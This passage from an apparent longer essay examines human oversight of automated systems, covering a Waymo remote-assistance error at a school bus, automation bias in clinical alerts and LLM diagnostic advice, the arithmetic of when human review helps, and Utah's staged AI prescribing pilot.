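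Finally, a clinical system often has no safe fallback comparable to a car pulling over. Stopping insulin protects against low glucose for a while but then becomes dangerous itself. Withholding a dose recommendation leaves the patient on the old dose, which was wrong for 78 percent of the simulated imatinib patients. Waiting for clearer evidence of sepsis delays treatment, and Dutta and colleagues cite an association between each hour of delay and a 4 percent increase in mortality. The safest response to doubtful data therefore depends on the treatment. For the imatinib patient it may be a repeat blood test on the current dose, while a patient with suspected sepsis may need antibiotics before the test results are back.

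## When a person is one of the layers

On the morning of January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up students with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The car then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to one of Waymo's remote assistance agents, who give driverless cars information or advice but don't drive them. The agent, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

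There was no crash. The account comes from the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), which doesn't name a cause. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

Waymo had finished its school-bus recall update two months earlier, and this time the car correctly stopped and only had to stay there. The error came from the remote agent, the layer above the car. Like any other layer, a remote agent has limited inputs and time, and is sometimes wrong.

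### Why "No" released the car

The prompt combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, so "No" could answer either. The prompt also left out that the car had already stopped and that a "No" might send it past children boarding a bus. An agent who knew this might have looked longer. The NTSB doesn't report which images the agent had or whether "not sure" was a possible answer.

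Other drivers may have contributed to the errors. Four had already passed the bus by the time the agent replied, and a fifth followed the Waymo. *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that the passing vehicles prompted the car's question, though the NTSB gives only the order of events. If the moving traffic misled both the car and the agent about the signals, their errors had a common cause.

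In a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), Waymo says its cars can reject advice and are designed to refuse unsafe paths. One car delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it. But a car can check a path against nearby objects much more easily than it can check a statement about a bus's signals, especially if its own perception is unsure about them. Passing the bus also didn't put the car on course to hit anyone, so a collision check would have allowed it. The rule that should have kept the car in place depended on the bus's signals, which the agent got wrong.

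A short calculation shows how much weight one answer deserves. Suppose the car puts the chance that the signals are active at 90 percent, and agents answer such questions wrongly 5 percent of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is still

0.9 × 0.05 / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) ≈ 32%

If passing an active bus is 100 times as bad as waiting for nothing, the car should wait whenever the chance that the bus is active exceeds about 1 percent. Even a second "No" from an independent agent would leave that chance at 2.4 percent. A "Yes" needs no confirmation, because a mistaken "Yes" only delays the car. It makes sense to give remote agents more authority to add caution than to remove it, as with the slow reasoning models that advise a fast planner.

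### Seventy agents for 3,000 cars

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 human agents are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. This ratio is possible because the agents only answer requests and don't watch the cars. According to Waymo's letter, the average wait for an answer is "a matter of seconds", and the car resolves most questions by itself before the answer arrives.

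A car moving at 15 metres per second covers 75 metres in five seconds, so this kind of help is too slow to prevent a collision, and Waymo doesn't use it for that. It suits a car that can safely wait. A person on board won't always have enough time either. In Tempe, the alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact.

Waymo judges its agents by correctness and handling time, and withdraws their certification immediately after a mistake until they complete remedial training. This gives agents reason to be both quick and careful, but the letter doesn't give the balance between the two incentives or the share of answers that are wrong. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report from Senator Markey's office on seven companies, found that none would disclose how often its agents intervene. Outsiders therefore can't estimate how often a wrong answer reaches a car.

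The same report discusses whether a slow connection or an agent without a US driver's licence could explain the Austin error, but neither seems likely. The agents without US licences work in the Philippines, and this agent was in Michigan. Waymo's typical one-way delay to its US centres is 0.15 seconds, and the stop arms were still out when the car set off.

All seven companies assured the senator that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but Waymo's car in Austin did not. Tesla lets its remote staff drive a car themselves as a last resort, at up to 10 miles per hour, which leaves fewer layers between a person's mistake and the car's movement.

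### Automation bias in prescribing

In Austin, a person overturned a machine's correct decision. Medical researchers have mostly studied the opposite problem, automation bias, in which people accept a machine's output when it is wrong. This bias can lead someone to act on a false alarm or miss a problem because no alarm appeared.

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) measured both effects in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*. They asked 120 medical students in their last two years of training to prescribe drugs for nine invented patients on a simulated hospital system. Each patient's list included one drug that was clearly dangerous for that patient. For three patients the system gave no alerts, for three it flagged the dangerous drug, and for three it flagged a safe drug instead of the dangerous one.

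| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student missed the dangerous drug | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Student withheld a safe drug | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |
| All prescribing errors | 320 | 132 | 597 |

Correct alerts cut total errors by 58.8 percent, and wrong alerts raised them by 86.6 percent. The increase is somewhat exaggerated because the counts of missed and withheld drugs cover 356 scenarios with wrong alerts but only 324 without alerts. If the error totals also come from these scenarios, the increase per scenario is closer to 70 percent.

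The researchers had told the students that alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check the built-in drug reference, which each alert linked to. Longer drug lists and interruptions made no significant difference. Experienced doctors might do better than these students.

At the reported rates, the system would reduce errors overall unless it gave wrong alerts for more than about 40 percent of patients, so these results don't mean that hospitals should turn alerts off. But they do suggest that a hospital whose alert fails silently, as the thyroid alert did when it stopped appearing for new amiodarone patients, may be worse off than one that never had the alert. The students caught about half of the dangerous drugs without any alerts, but only 22 percent when a system that usually flagged such drugs missed one.

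Experience reduces the bias toward accepting an AI's suggestions but doesn't remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones.

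Some evidence also comes from outside simulations. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms on which a computer had wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10 percent led to unnecessary drug treatment. They rejected a far larger share of the errors than the students did, perhaps because they had the heart trace in front of them.

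### Wrong advice from language models

Language models explain their diagnoses in fluent prose, which might make their errors harder to reject. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial of how such errors affect physicians, run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors in three of the six recommendations.

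| | Sound advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Correct leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

These averages include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the whole loss came from the other three, it was about 28 points per case on the reasoning score. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* also reports that only about 70 percent of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

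The trial had no group without AI, so it shows that wrong advice is worse than right advice but not that it is worse than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulation with 223 health professionals that did make that comparison. Correct advice multiplied the likelihood (presumably the odds) of an accurate decision by ten, and wrong advice reduced accuracy below the level without AI.

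Physicians can also trust a model too little. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, found no significant improvement when physicians had GPT-4 as well as conventional resources. Yet *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that the model did well on its own. Some of its correct answers evidently didn't make it into the physicians' decisions.

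### Alert fatigue

People also learn to dismiss alerts. After many irrelevant ones, they may respond less carefully to all of them, which is known as alert fatigue. Prescribers interviewed for *A qualitative study of prescribing errors among multi-professional prescribers* described excessive alerts as disruptive. According to the study, evidence on how many alerts are best is weak.

The students in Lyell's experiment overrode 8.3 percent of the correct alerts. That rate is probably lower than on a busy ward, because each student faced only about six planned alerts in total, too few to become tired of them.

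Hospitals often track how many alerts their staff override, but this number doesn't show whether staff overrode the right ones. About 13 of every 100 patients flagged by the sepsis model in Michigan had sepsis. A perfect clinician would override the other 87 alerts. An exhausted clinician who overrode 87 at random would dismiss about 11 of the 13 real cases. Both have an override rate of 87 percent, so a hospital has to check what happened to the patients whose alerts were overridden.

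### When review does more harm than good

It may seem that adding a human reviewer can only make a system safer. But a reviewer who catches some errors will also overrule some correct answers. Let e be the share of cases the system gets wrong, c the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of correct answers that the reviewer wrongly overrules. The error rate after review is

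e (1 − c) + (1 − e) f

Suppose the system errs in 10 percent of cases and the reviewer catches 40 percent of those errors, which leaves errors in 6 percent of cases. If the reviewer also overrules 3 percent of the correct answers, this adds 2.7 points, for a total error rate of 8.7 percent. If the reviewer overrules 5 percent of them, this adds 4.5 points and the total is 10.5 percent, which is worse than no review.

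The two effects balance when f equals e c / (1 − e). With a reviewer who catches 40 percent of errors, this gives:

| System's error rate | Review helps only if the reviewer overrules fewer correct answers than |
|---|---|
| 20% | 10% |
| 10% | 4.4% |
| 5% | 2.1% |
| 1% | 0.4% |

As a system improves, it becomes harder for a reviewer to improve its results. A reviewer who helped when the software erred in a fifth of cases can make the results worse after an upgrade, even while working the same way. The reviewer may also get worse with time. Drabiak (2022), in *Leveraging law and ethics to promote safe and reliable AI/ML in healthcare*, warns that physicians who rely heavily on AI can lose skills they need to spot its errors.

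Lyell's students rejected 35.7 percent of the false alerts and 8.3 percent of the correct ones, which gives a rough idea of real values. At those rates, their review would reduce wrong decisions only if more than about 19 percent of alerts were false.

The formula counts all mistakes equally, but they often aren't equally harmful. If an uncorrected system error does ten times as much harm as a mistaken override, the 4.4 percent in the table becomes 44 percent, and even an error-prone reviewer is worth having. For the students' alerts, a mistaken override does more harm, because it gives the patient a dangerous drug, while obeying a false alert usually only withholds a useful one.

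A designer can also send the reviewer only the cases that the system marks as uncertain. Suppose the system with the 10 percent error rate marks 20 of every 100 cases, and these contain eight of its ten errors. The reviewer who overrules 5 percent of correct answers now lowers the error rate to 7.4 percent, whereas reviewing every case raised it to 10.5 percent. The benefit depends on how well the system's confidence is calibrated, since the reviewer never sees errors the system makes confidently.

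### What has helped reviewers

Telling people to be careful doesn't seem to be enough. Lyell's students were warned and the Pakistani physicians had 20 hours of training, but both groups still followed a lot of wrong advice. Neither study had a comparison group without the warning or training, so these may have helped a little.

Showing the model's reasoning has also worked poorly. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians diagnosed each case on their own, again after seeing a model's answer, and a third time after seeing its reasoning. When the model's answer was biased, the physicians' answers often stayed the same or got worse, and seeing the reasoning did not reduce this effect. The estimates are extremely imprecise, with a confidence interval for the odds ratio from about 7 to 6,921, so a modest benefit is possible. A plausible explanation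 for the result is that a model can usually write a convincing argument for its own mistake.

The original data, such as a heart trace or camera image, at least don't come from the model. But people may not look at the data even when they are available. The students could open the drug reference with one click from every false alert, yet they still followed 64.3 percent of those alerts.

Giving physicians a second opinion on a model's advice has worked better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, and a score and traffic-light colour for each recommendation. The score was the average rating from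 three language models of different families. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, with a 95 percent interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

The result is encouraging, but planted errors are probably easier for other models to spot than natural ones. If all the models have learned the same mistake, the physician gets a wrong diagnosis with a green light, which could be more persuasive than the diagnosis alone. The trial also can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure.

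Another approach is to ask for the person's judgment before showing the machine's. In *From tool to teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested a system in which the clinician and the AI each assessed a case and the AI then compared the two assessments. Among 70 clinicians, accuracy was 82 percent when the clinician went first and 85 percent when the AI did, compared with 75 percent with conventional resources. Separate assessments followed by a comparison seem to help, but the trial doesn't support the idea that the person has to go first. These figures are for overall accuracy, and the best order might be different when the AI's advice is wrong.

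The trial also revealed a bias in the other direction, from clinician to AI. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses matched the AI's output 48 percent of the time when the AI went second and 3 percent when it went first, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*. The AI was told to reason independently but evidently copied the clinician. A clinician who takes such agreement as confirmation is mostly seeing their own opinion repeated. Designers can prevent this by hiding each side's answer from the other until both have finished.

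### Staged oversight in Utah

If review is imperfect and takes physicians' time, regulators must decide how much of it a new system needs and when to reduce it. Utah is trying to do this in stages. On October 5, 2026, Nolla Health began a pilot in which an AI issues initial prescriptions for acne (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The pilot lasts a year and covers only treatments applied to the skin (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*).

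| Patients | What a physician does | What happens to an error the physician spots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves every prescription | It never reaches the patient |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews decisions afterwards | The patient may already have the drug |
| After 500 | Checks a weekly sample | Most errors fall outside the sample |

The state had already used a similar plan for Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* explains that physicians verify the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and then check a random sample of about 10 percent. In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension. One of its concerns was that patients who keep renewing without an assessment may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. Checking renewals against the old prescription won't reveal this,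 because a renewal can match the prescription exactly even when the treatment no longer suits the patient.

The Utah Division of Professional Licensing (2026) replied that the pilot already included many of the suggested safeguards and promised to involve the board more. The law firm Hooper Lundy reports that the incidents so far ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". That assessment compares the AI with its supervising clinicians, so it would leave out mistakes that both made.

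Nolla's thresholds of 100 and 500 patients can rule out frequent errors but not rare ones. If a reviewer who catches every harmful prescription finds none among the first 100 patients, the true rate is below about 3 percent with 95 percent confidence. If the reviewer catches only 40 percent, the limit rises to 7.5 percent. An error that affects one patient in 1,000 has a 61 percent chance of not occurring in the first 500.

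Sampling is slow to reveal a new problem. Suppose the AI writes 200 prescriptions a week, a physician checks 20 of them, and a fault makes 1 percent of prescriptions wrong. The first faulty prescription appears in the sample after five or six weeks on average. If the physician catches only 40 percent of errors, the first detection takes about 13 weeks, and by then about 26 patients have received a wrong prescription. That delay may be acceptable for acne creams, where mistakes are usually mild, but not for insulin or heart drugs.

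Counting patients also works only if the software stays the same. Waymo's cars had driven millions of miles before the August 2025 software release that led to the school-bus recall. If Nolla changes its model after the 500th patient, the earlier approvals are weaker evidence about the new version, and it would be safer to have a physician approve every prescription again.
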